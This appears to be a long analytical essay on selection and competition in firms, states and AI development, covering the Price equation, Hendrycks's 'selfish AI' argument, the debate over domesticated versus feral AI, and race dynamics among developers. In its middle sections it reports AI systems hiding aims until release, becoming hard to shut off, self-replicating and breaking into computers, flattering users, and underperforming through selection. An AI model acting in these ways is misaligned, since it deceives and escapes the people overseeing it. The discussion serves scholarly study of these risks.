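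Selection also can't go beyond what some firm already does. If the three firms kept their policies and growth rates, average delegation would reach about 0.67 after ten periods and 0.75 after twenty, but it would never quite reach firm C's 0.8. The average can exceed 0.8 only if some firm tries a higher level, and firms try new things because people in them decide to.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

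The managers could have added the 0.1 for different reasons. They might have liked the technology and adopted it without thinking about competitors. They might have watched firm C and feared ending up like firm A. This would be anticipatory adjustment, a change people make because they fear being outcompeted, before any competitor has been eliminated. Or a regulator might have told all three firms to automate. The second term is 0.1 in each case, so a researcher with only these figures could not tell why the managers made the change.

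*Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of institutional evolution* fairly describes what some social scientists hope to do with this method.

The 2022 paper with that title applies the Price equation to online communities and calls everything in the second term, which covers change within each community, "stochastic", or random. That label doesn't suit firms, because managers often make such changes deliberately. The paper also cautions, in effect, that growth measures a trait's benefit only where the trait causes the growth. Firm C may have grown because it had better data, not because it used AI heavily.

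A change inside one organisation may also be selection among its parts. *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (2025) applies the Price equation to incomes in American cities, then applies it again within each unit, from communities down to small groups of blocks. The same method can be applied to a company. If head office gives bigger budgets to the departments that automate most, the company's overall level of delegation rises even though no department delegates more than before. This is a change within the firm when measured at the level of the whole firm and selection when measured across departments, but it also results from a decision the finance director made.

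The first term can reflect deliberate choices. Firm C grew because customers, lenders or governments gave it business, and some of them may have known what they were favouring. A health ministry that buys only from suppliers with automated claims is selecting among firms as a pigeon breeder selects among pigeons. So the size of either term doesn't show whether anyone chose the outcome.

### Competition among states

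States also compete, with no government above them. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe asks how far this competition determines the course of technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely on its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, because they study different scales. A historian who follows one invention closely finds arguments, accidents and decisions that could have gone another way, but over centuries and continents, societies that started out very differently end up with much the same weapons and industries.

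Dafoe proposes a mechanism he calls "military–economic adaptationism", in which economic and military competition rules out options that would leave a society too weak, and people choose freely among the rest. A nineteenth-century government, for example, could choose the gauge, the route and whether the track was state or privately owned, but it could hardly choose to have no railways if its neighbours could move an army to the border by train. The mechanism has less force where several arrangements do about equally well, or where rivals are far away. Dafoe therefore treats it as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which leaves room for milder views in which society shapes technology.

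In "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Dafoe and their co-authors similarly argue that competitive pressure shapes the internal structure of states, and that technology affects which structures are competitive. The anarchy of the title is the absence of a world government. If the argument is right, an arrangement that people value may have spread partly because it made states strong, and it could become less common when technology changes.

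Competition may also weaken states' dependence on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that states have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that could replace its clerks and soldiers with AI might be in a similar position, and its rivals would then have a reason to replace theirs.

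The history of the state offers some support for selection. Territorial states with one sovereign once existed in Europe alongside city-states and leagues of trading towns. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, attributes their success partly to economic order within their borders, including common weights and measures, which went along with a greater capacity to wage war. But Spruyt also gives weight to recognition by other rulers, who found it easier to deal with a partner whose authority had a clear border. Part of the selection therefore consisted of rulers deciding whom to treat as an equal.

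Over the past two centuries, states seem to have adopted new technologies more because they feared their rivals than because competition eliminated the states that didn't. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that states adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. Governments also tended to promote technology when they were concerned about rising international competition. This is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but it does so because leaders want to avoid attack or coercion. Nearly all of that effect would fall in the second term of the Price equation, which covers change within states rather than selection among them.

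Japan shows how complete such an adjustment can be. The Tokugawa shoguns tightly limited foreign contact for more than two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and the government could not turn them away. Within about twenty-five years Japan had railways, a conscript army and a new form of government. No rival had conquered it. Japanese leaders chose the reforms, argued over them and fought a civil war along the way, but they would probably not have chosen them if the warships had not come.

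There is also reason to doubt that competition leaves states with only one viable policy. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) traces neorealism back to evolutionary economics. Neorealism explains how states behave by the lack of a world government. Rendall argues that a state can survive under many policies, which helps explain why reckless aggression, such as Russia's war on Ukraine, remains common. Since 1945 conquest has very rarely wiped out a recognised state, so a country that kept humans in charge of its ministries would be unlikely to vanish for that reason. It might still lose influence, a weaker penalty that could be enough to worry its leaders.

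### Productivity in factories and shops

Economists have measured selection among businesses most carefully in studies of productivity. When an industry comes to produce more from the same inputs, its businesses may have improved, or better ones may have taken the place of worse ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, separated these effects using records of individual American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987. They split the growth into four parts:

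- *Within*: improvement at plants that stayed open, counted at their original size.
- *Between*: growth in the market share of plants that were already more productive than average.
- *Cross*: an extra amount that is positive if the plants that improved most also gained share.
- *Net entry*: the effect of new plants replacing those that closed.

| Measure of productivity | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
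|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for all inputs | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Output per hour of work | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |

Improvement inside existing plants was the largest part on both measures. The between term, the closest match to selection among surviving plants in the Price equation, was close to zero, so plants that were already more productive did not, on the whole, take much business from the rest. The large cross term in the first row means that plants gained share as they improved. This belongs in the equation's second term, because the plants themselves had changed. Most of the selection in these figures therefore comes from plants opening and closing, which accounts for a quarter to a third of the growth.

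These shares depend on the method. A variant that weights each plant by its average share over the decade splits the cross term between the first two parts, which raises within-plant improvement to 65% and the between part to 10% in the first row. According to the abstract of Foster and colleagues' paper, the results are somewhat sensitive to such choices and vary across industries and with the business cycle, and net entry contributes more over longer periods because selection and learning have more time. A one-year study would therefore make selection look weaker than a ten-year study would.

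Entry and exit can matter far more elsewhere. In *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (2020), Asturias, Hur and colleagues applied the same method to factories in Chile and Korea and found that entry and exit accounted for a larger share of productivity growth when the economy was growing fast. Loren Brandt and co-authors (2012) put the share at 72% for Chinese manufacturing. If AI brings rapid growth and many new firms, selection could be stronger than it was in American factories in the 1980s.

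Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found that new shops displacing much less productive ones accounted for virtually all of the growth in American retailing's output per hour in the 1990s. Much of this turnover took place inside firms, as chains opened new shops and closed old ones. The overall pattern resembles natural selection among shops, even though the chains' directors decided which of their shops to close.

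*Superstars or Super-Villains* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, uses a newer method by Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec that sorts firms into survivors, entrants and exiters. An entrant raises average productivity only if it is more productive than the survivors in the later year. A closure raises it only if the closed firm was less productive than the survivors in the earlier year. The same method could be applied to delegation. If established insurers delegated 60% of their decisions on average, and a new insurer that delegated 90% took a tenth of the market, it would raise the industry's average by 3 percentage points. The basic Price equation cannot account for a new firm, which has no predecessor to compare it with.

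None of these studies measured how much competition contributed to the improvement within plants. The iron mines around the Great Lakes suggest that it can contribute a great deal. In the early 1980s, Brazilian ore began to undercut American and Canadian mines. James Schmitz found in a 2005 article that output per hour, which had changed little for a long time, then roughly doubled within a few years. Most of the gain came at mines that stayed open, where managers and unions gave up work rules they had long defended. Some mines did close, so the threat was real, but measuring competition's effect by closures alone would have left out most of it.

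Premise 3 says that those who hold back lose ground. These studies are better evidence that managers fear this than that it happens to most firms. They also concern productivity, so their results apply to AI only if delegating more to it makes a firm more productive. It may often do so, but an insurer whose AI agents misprice storm risk could grow quickly for years and then go bankrupt in one season. Selection would eventually remove that insurer and might favour those that kept human underwriters, but by then other insurers may have copied it and let their underwriters go.

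### A handful of developers

Frontier developers are a poor fit for Alchian's model of many firms trying different things, because there are few of them and they watch one another closely. When one releases a successful kind of product, the others often follow within months. This copying reduces the variance that selection needs. So competition among developers could be intense while the first term of the Price equation, which measures selection, stayed close to zero. Nearly all the change would then come from managers who adjust in advance.

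Luck is also harder to rule out when there are few firms. If growth had nothing to do with how much a developer delegated, the heaviest delegator among five would still have a one in five chance of growing fastest, compared with one in 200 among 200 insurers. Selection in a small group can also be sudden, because the average may barely change for years and then shift when a single firm fails. Suppose five developers of equal size delegate 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 of their research decisions, an average of 0.50. If the one that delegates least fails and the others share its business equally, the average rises to 0.55.

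Investors can postpone that bankruptcy. Alchian's firms had to make profits to survive, whereas a developer can lose money for as long as investors cover the losses. Investors then do much of the selecting, based on what they expect to succeed. If they believe cautious developers will lose, a cautious developer may run short of money before it loses any customers. This is still selection, but it is done by identifiable people who could change their minds.

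Slack, the resources that an organisation has beyond what it needs to survive, gives managers room to keep a costly policy. Suppose two developers start at the same size and reinvest all their profits. One grows by 20% a year, and the other grows by 15% because it pays people to check its AI systems' research. After five years the careful developer has about 45% of their combined business instead of half. Its share has shrunk, as premise 3 predicts, but it has doubled in size and can keep paying its checkers. Falling behind would do much more damage if nearly all customers switched to the best model overnight. A developer's freedom to keep a costly policy therefore depends on how much less the runners-up earn than the leader.

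A company that alone controlled the most capable AI would have the most freedom, because competition would have no rivals to select between. It could slow down without losing customers. If it sped up instead, it could hardly blame the market, and its decision would come close to choosing the outcome. In practice, it might still fear new entrants or foreign competitors, and the prospect of a monopoly could intensify the race to gain one.

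State backing weakens selection among companies. A government that regards a developer as essential to national security may rescue it whatever its policies, so a careful developer and a reckless one might both survive. But if the government is worried about other states, the developer comes under pressure from ministers instead of customers. Governments can also deliberately change which traits competition selects for. If armed forces and hospitals bought only systems that left certain decisions to people, developers that offered such systems would grow faster, and competition would favour keeping humans involved, at least in that part of the market.

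Companies that use AI are much closer to the many competing firms Alchian described. Thousands of insurers, hauliers and shops compete, many with thin margins and no government ready to save them, and they differ widely in how much they delegate to AI. Selection therefore better explains how delegation might spread through the economy than why a few developers build AI so fast. But even a company like Marlow is more likely to drop its signatures after losing some brokers than to keep them until it closes.

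## Whether AI systems themselves evolve by natural selection

Every time an insurer like Marlow replaces its claims agent with a faster one, it helps one AI design spread and another disappear. Enough such purchases could change what AI systems are like, just as the growth and closure of firms can change an industry. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that the change would be for the worse.

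- AI systems differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet the conditions for natural selection.
- Competition between companies and between states weakens human control over which systems spread.
- Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.

Therefore the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls Lewontin's conditions for natural selection variation, retention and differential fitness. AI systems vary because users such as armies and advertisers want different things from them. Retention means each version resembles the one before, which doesn't require reproduction. A developer that trains a model from scratch still reuses the architecture, data and training methods that worked last time. Differential fitness means some variants spread faster than others, as popular products do. Web browsers show how this can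 work outside biology. After users abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft turned to a new browser built on the same underlying technology as Google Chrome, its rival.

Hendrycks uses chess to argue that human control over AI is weakening. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, taught itself chess by playing millions of games and could also learn Go, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Developers accepted this because learned systems performed better. Hendrycks also expects companies to stop checking an AI agent's work after months without an error, and later to give it vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Once AI systems design their own successors, people would also have less influence over the next generation. The chess example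 is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to direct, since today's models follow instructions in plain English and Deep Blue could not.

### Selfishness without malice

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps something spread, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and the fluke with it. This behaviour is selfish even though the fluke bears the ant no ill will. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person without work is often selfish in the same sense, even if it has no aims concerning that person.

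The main example is about side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. Suppose two agents at different companies each try to raise their company's profits. One has instructions never to break the law. The other may break it if nobody is likely to notice, or if the fine would be smaller than the gain. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use the illegal options, but when it does, its company earns more, and other companies then adopt agents like it.

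The example assumes that customers respond only to what an agent does. If a shipping line could tell that an insurer's agent would cheat whenever cheating was safe, it might refuse to deal with that insurer and give its business to the one whose agent has the strict rule. Weak constraints are therefore an advantage mainly where outsiders can't tell which agents have them.

Selection could also favour systems that are hard to switch off. A company will more readily drop an agent that it can remove in an afternoon than an equally good one that runs its payroll, email and accounts. After a few years, agents that are hard to remove will be more common, even if no agent tried to survive. An agent that only seems useful can also spread if its users can't tell the difference.

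Under the broad definition, however, even a hearing aid that sells well because it helps people would count as selfish, because it has traits that make it spread. Natural selection would then favour selfishness by definition, and that would be no cause for alarm. The conclusion is alarming only if AI systems spread through traits that harm people, so the argument has to show that harmful traits will do better than helpful ones.

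### Domesticated and feral AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this establishes very little. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of evolution. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents, and another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. In a textbook case, populations change through small variations, and individuals inherit their traits from very few parents.

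AI development is far from evolution by natural selection. A new model has no clear line of descent, because companies copy ideas from competitors and from openly published models, which biologists would call horizontal transmission. Engineers also replace whole designs at once. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do, and they keep the results they want. Boudry and Friederich think this foresight matters most when people decide what to keep. A breeder who kept only the gentlest puppies would end up with gentle dogs even if the variations were random.

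Horizontal copying is a weak reason for comfort, because it could spread a harmful trait between AI companies. Antibiotic resistance spreads faster because bacteria pass the genes for it to unrelated bacteria. Foresight is a better reason for comfort, because it affects which traits spread.

Boudry and Friederich's main analogy is domestication. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Dogs that attack people rarely get to breed, so selection has made many breeds obedient. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out models that deceive people or seek dominance. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people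 have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI weapons to kill.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through the argument. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including dog breeding, but the tendency to produce selfishness is specific to blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Showing that AI systems meet the conditions therefore doesn't show that they will become selfish. This objection is logically right, but Hendrycks has a separate reason to expect selfish AI: competition will push the people who select AI systems to choose badly.

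Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has not made other dangerous technologies less safe. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer as well. These cases show that competition does not always erode safety. But airline passengers bear the risk themselves, and strict regulators oversee both industries. An insurer that buys an AI agent to handle claims has less reason to care about the agent's mistakes if they hurt mainly the claimants. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and because engineers understand it less well than they understand reactors, but they don't see why either difficulty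 would favour selfishness.

An AI system that understood how developers choose models might hide its selfish aims until after its release. Boudry and Friederich answer that this scenario assumes the selfish aims that the argument was meant to explain. That is a fair reply to an argument about evolution, but a model could acquire such aims by accident in training and be just as dangerous. They do not rule this out, and claim only that natural selection would not be the cause.

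Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", as animals do when they escape and breed outside human control. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, selection could make them dominant and very hard to switch off, and Boudry and Friederich think this could gravely endanger human societies. Such a contest might arise by mistake or be set up on purpose. Earlier domestication would not necessarily prevent AI systems from going feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many have gone feral anyway.

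### Cowen's demand for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen notes that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80% and asks for a formal model to support such confidence. Cowen wants any such model to include two assumptions. First, people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can reward an AI system for good results by contract, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. If an AI system still worked too little, people would stop investing in it. The second assumption is shakier, because the reward must motivate the AI system and someone must be able to tell whether the work was good.

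Biologists already have a formula that can express the assumption about pleasing people. It extends the Price equation's selection term to two traits at once. Let *u* be how useful an AI system is to its buyers, and let *c* be how easily people can correct or stop it. If copies inherit both traits fully, selection changes average controllability in one generation by

Δ*c̄* = *g* × Var(*c*) + *h* × Cov(*c*, *u*)

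- *g* is the selection gradient for controllability, meaning how much faster a system spreads if it is more controllable but no more useful.
- *h* is the selection gradient for usefulness, meaning how much faster a system spreads if it is more useful but no more controllable.
- Var(*c*) is how widely systems differ in controllability.
- Cov(*c*, *u*) is positive if the more useful systems also tend to be more controllable, and negative if they tend to be less so.

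Suppose the variance is 1, the covariance is −0.5 and *h* is 0.4. Buyers' preference for useful systems then lowers controllability by 0.2 per generation, even though no buyer wants that. Controllability falls unless *g* is at least 0.2, which means buyers must reward it at least half as strongly as usefulness. If the covariance were zero or positive, any preference for controllable systems would raise controllability. Cowen's assumption that people choose what pleases them therefore can't show whether controllability will rise or fall without an estimate of the covariance.

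### A market that produced bad calculators

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* demonstrates this mechanism in a small experiment. Twenty AI agents received the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent then replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

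In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit for every token (a piece of text such as a short word) they produced. An agent that used 309 tokens a round, the starting average in this market, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth. For comparison, the researchers ran a version without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round. They ran every version ten times.

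| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The charge per token made the agents much worse at arithmetic, though no rule penalised correct answers. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so agents that used fewer tokens also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. By the end of the token market, prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". No agent could have planned this, because the researchers never told the agents about the payments or gave them any feedback. Rewording alone doesn't explain the decline either, since accuracy tended to rise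 when removal was random.

Humans controlled all the copying in this experiment, so the agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's standard, yet they still developed a trait nobody had asked for. But the token market paid as much for wrong answers as for right ones, whereas real customers who checked the sums would soon have stopped paying. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* notes that bad work is less likely to succeed where people verify it, and that in some fields they can't or don't. The agents also became useless rather than powerful, so the result is better evidence that selection can have unwanted side effects than that AI will seek dominance.

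### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the goals and control the copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves and people set no goals. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they find the breeder scenario much less reassuring than the word "domesticated" suggests. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers bred animals for traits that had no bearing on control, such as milk yield, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive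 people and escape control. In the formula's terms, Müller, Szathmáry and Steels expect the covariance to be negative.

They also warn that any imperfect limit on copying will favour the systems best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The danger does not require superhuman intelligence either, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. They therefore want humans to have complete, central control over the copying of AI systems. In the part of the paper's abstract that The Living Library reprints, they also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material.

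Boudry replied in a short letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", whose argument had already appeared in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry gives the fullest version in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program needs to understand only chess. An agent that buys supplies for a company needs to understand people, money and computer systems, and that knowledge would also help it evade control.

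Müller and colleagues also objected that AI has no single breeder. Users can modify a model with published weights, and a platform may prefer systems that hold users' attention even if the original developer wanted docile ones. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will take over. If a criminal breeds AI for cyberattacks, the harm comes from the criminal's aims and not from blind evolution. Boudry is right about this, but buyers with different tastes can still share some preferences. Nearly all of them prefer a cheaper agent, and that preference alone can produce the effects seen in the token market.

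They also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. In Tierra, a simulated world where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, parasites and deception evolved, but the programs could not leave the simulation. The PNAS paper presents a newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario because its coding agents modify themselves and produce offspring. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of having offspring depends mostly on its scores in coding tests that people chose, which makes the system a highly automated breeding programme.

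In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge it only by its outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which the systems broke into computers to make the copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but warn that it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They call for precautions now because the worst outcome experts consider possible is the collapse of human society.

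In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged by outward traits. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But dog breeders could tolerate an occasional failure, because one vicious dog can bite only a few people. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in ten million uses. A developer that tests it a million times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If people then use the model a billion times a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day, and every copy will have the same flaw.

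The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but objects that a general rule of precaution ignores the benefits lost by rejecting a technology. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting the feral kind. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until it can be measured. They propose that developers and regulators assess, as well as the usual risks, an AI system's ability to evolve.

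### What selection acts on in machine learning

A model that answers badly in training is usually only adjusted, whereas a wolf that hunts badly may starve. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the numbers inside a model), architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". If so, training gives a model no particular reason to protect itself. Drexler adds that a single AI system may now consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so it contains no lasting individual with an interest in surviving.

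This describes how developers build AI better than it describes what happens afterwards. Once the systems are built, companies keep or drop whole agents and copy the prompts and tools of those that do well. An AI system also doesn't need to have evolved through a struggle for survival to do things that nobody asked for. Boudry writes that if nobody asks these systems anything, they will sit there until the end of time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did have tasks, but the attack wasn't part of them. Their behaviour emerged in less than a week, so natural selection over many generations can't explain it. The incident is evidence against the view that AI is a passive tool, but it doesn't support Hendrycks's account of where the danger comes from.

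Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that users and developers select AI for its usefulness, which makes it the opposite of selfish. A common stage of training similarly strengthens the responses that people approve of and weakens the rest. The result is a submissive system that tends to flatter its users. Heylighen thinks this creates a different danger, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce unhealthy or delusional beliefs, and some users have become psychotic or killed themselves after such conversations. Hendrycks also expects training to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. So Cowen is probably right that AI will evolve to please people, but this may not help them.

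### Whether a breeder under pressure is choosing

Both sides accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and think that blind selection among them would be dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether competition weakens human control over selection. That depends on whether developers and buyers can recognise harmful traits, and whether they will keep rejecting them when doing so costs money. People still decide which models to release, which supports Boudry and Friederich's position. But control over copying protects people only from traits that somebody notices and is willing to pay to avoid.

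Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeding that falls between deliberate and blind selection. A farmer who keeps the best sheep and eats the rest may have no plan for the breed, yet the breed changes over the generations. Some biologists doubt that domestication was ever mainly under human control. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) argues that domestic species emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control.

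Dog breeding shows how competition can limit what any one person's choices change. Bulldog breeders long favoured flat faces, which won prizes at shows, and many of the dogs had trouble breathing. A breeder who preferred longer muzzles would have won fewer prizes and sold fewer puppies. Each breeder made a choice about each litter, but none could have changed the breed alone. The Kennel Club, which writes the standard that judges in Britain follow, had far more power over the outcome, and in 2009 it revised the standard to discourage extreme features.

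A developer that releases a more capable but less controllable model to avoid losing customers is in the bulldog breeder's position. It chooses to release the model but doesn't choose what AI as a whole becomes. The bodies most like the Kennel Club are governments, large buyers and the organisations that design the tests on which developers compete. If they know that their criteria favour systems that people can't control, and keep those criteria, they are choosing that result or at least accepting it. Feral AI systems would be the only case in which nobody chooses which ones spread, and even then somebody may have released them on purpose or failed to secure them.

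## The argument that nobody is deciding to speed up AI

A developer may release a model before it is ready because it expects its competitors to release theirs. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call this kind of danger structural risk, because it comes from the incentives and situation surrounding a technology. They contrast it with misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and with accidents, where an AI system does something that nobody intended. If one person behaved differently, for example if an engineer took more care, misuse or an accident could become much less likely, but structural risk would stay about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

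Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

An apparent accident can also have structural causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

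Pressure explains why particular engineers switched off Uber's brakes, but they still chose to do it, and their managers could have forbidden it. The word "structural" can make such decisions seem blameless. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarks in a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

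Incentives also differ from selection in that they work through what people expect, while selection works through which organisations survive and grow. Uber's engineers responded to an incentive, since they acted before any company had lost business because of cautious braking. Frontier developers also mostly adjust in advance, so incentives explain their speed better than selection does. A credible promise or a new law can change an incentive immediately by changing what people expect.

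### Why each developer might keep going

The argument that nobody chooses the pace of AI applies the general argument about competition to frontier developers.

- Each developer would prefer AI to advance more slowly.
- A developer that slowed down alone would lose its position and barely change the overall pace.
- Nobody can bind all the developers to slow down together.

Therefore competition sets the pace, and nobody decides it.

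How much a developer can change by acting alone depends on its replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing about as soon. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of the next one and pauses for a year. The second developer catches up after three months and continues, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only three months. The delay would be longer if the second developer had been copying the leader's ideas, or had been hurrying mainly because it was behind. It would be shorter if the leader's engineers resigned and joined a competitor.

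### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when competition forces developers to race. Two developers each choose to go slowly or fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how good each result is for the developer making the choice.

| Developer's choice | If the other goes slowly | If the other goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 in one version, 2 in another | 1 |

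Two developers get 3 each if both go slowly and 1 each if both go fast, so both prefer going slowly together. But if a developer that goes fast alone gets 4, going fast is better for each developer whatever the other does. It earns 4 instead of 3 against a slow competitor and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument about pace assumes that AI developers are in one.

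If a lone fast developer gets only 2, going fast is still the best response to a fast competitor, but going slowly is the best response to a slow one. Both developers going slowly and both going fast are then Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. This version is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, though each could catch a hare alone.

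In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on trust. If a developer thinks the other will go slowly with probability *p*, going slowly is worth 3*p* on average. Going fast is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*. Going slowly is therefore better if *p* is above one half. More generally, if a lone fast developer gets *T*, and *T* is less than 3, going slowly is better when

*p* > 1/(4 − *T*)

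If the payoff for going fast alone were 2.5, the required trust would rise to two thirds. Once the payoff reaches 3, a developer has no reason to prefer going slowly, even with complete trust.

Developers can sometimes escape the prisoner's dilemma too, if they play it repeatedly and can see each other's choices. Each could go slowly until the other went fast, and then go fast for good. A developer that broke the arrangement would gain 1 in that round and lose 2 in every later round. It would not expect to gain overall if each round had at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. The arrangement fails if the first developer to reach some level of AI wins permanently, because there would be no later rounds.

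A government could also change the payoffs by fining each fast developer 1.5. A lone fast developer would then get 2.5 instead of 4, and two fast developers would get −0.5 each. Each developer would do better by going slowly, whatever the other did.

So competition forces a race only when the payoffs are of a certain kind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. People who want their country to build it first usually believe it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control over everyone else.

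Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change three of its payoffs. They lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and loss of control over AI. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead might not bring a decisive advantage. Competitors could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it, and the winner might lose control of its own AI. They raise the value of holding back together from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and check one another's compliance. The result is a stag hunt in which a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its opponent holding back is greater than one in three.

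Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers. Even their order depends on judgement, and someone who thought a six-month lead would be decisive could reasonably put 4 back. Their argument is also about countries. A country would suffer most of the harm if its own AI caused a catastrophe, whereas a company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Companies may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in a stag hunt.

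### How rivalry reduces caution

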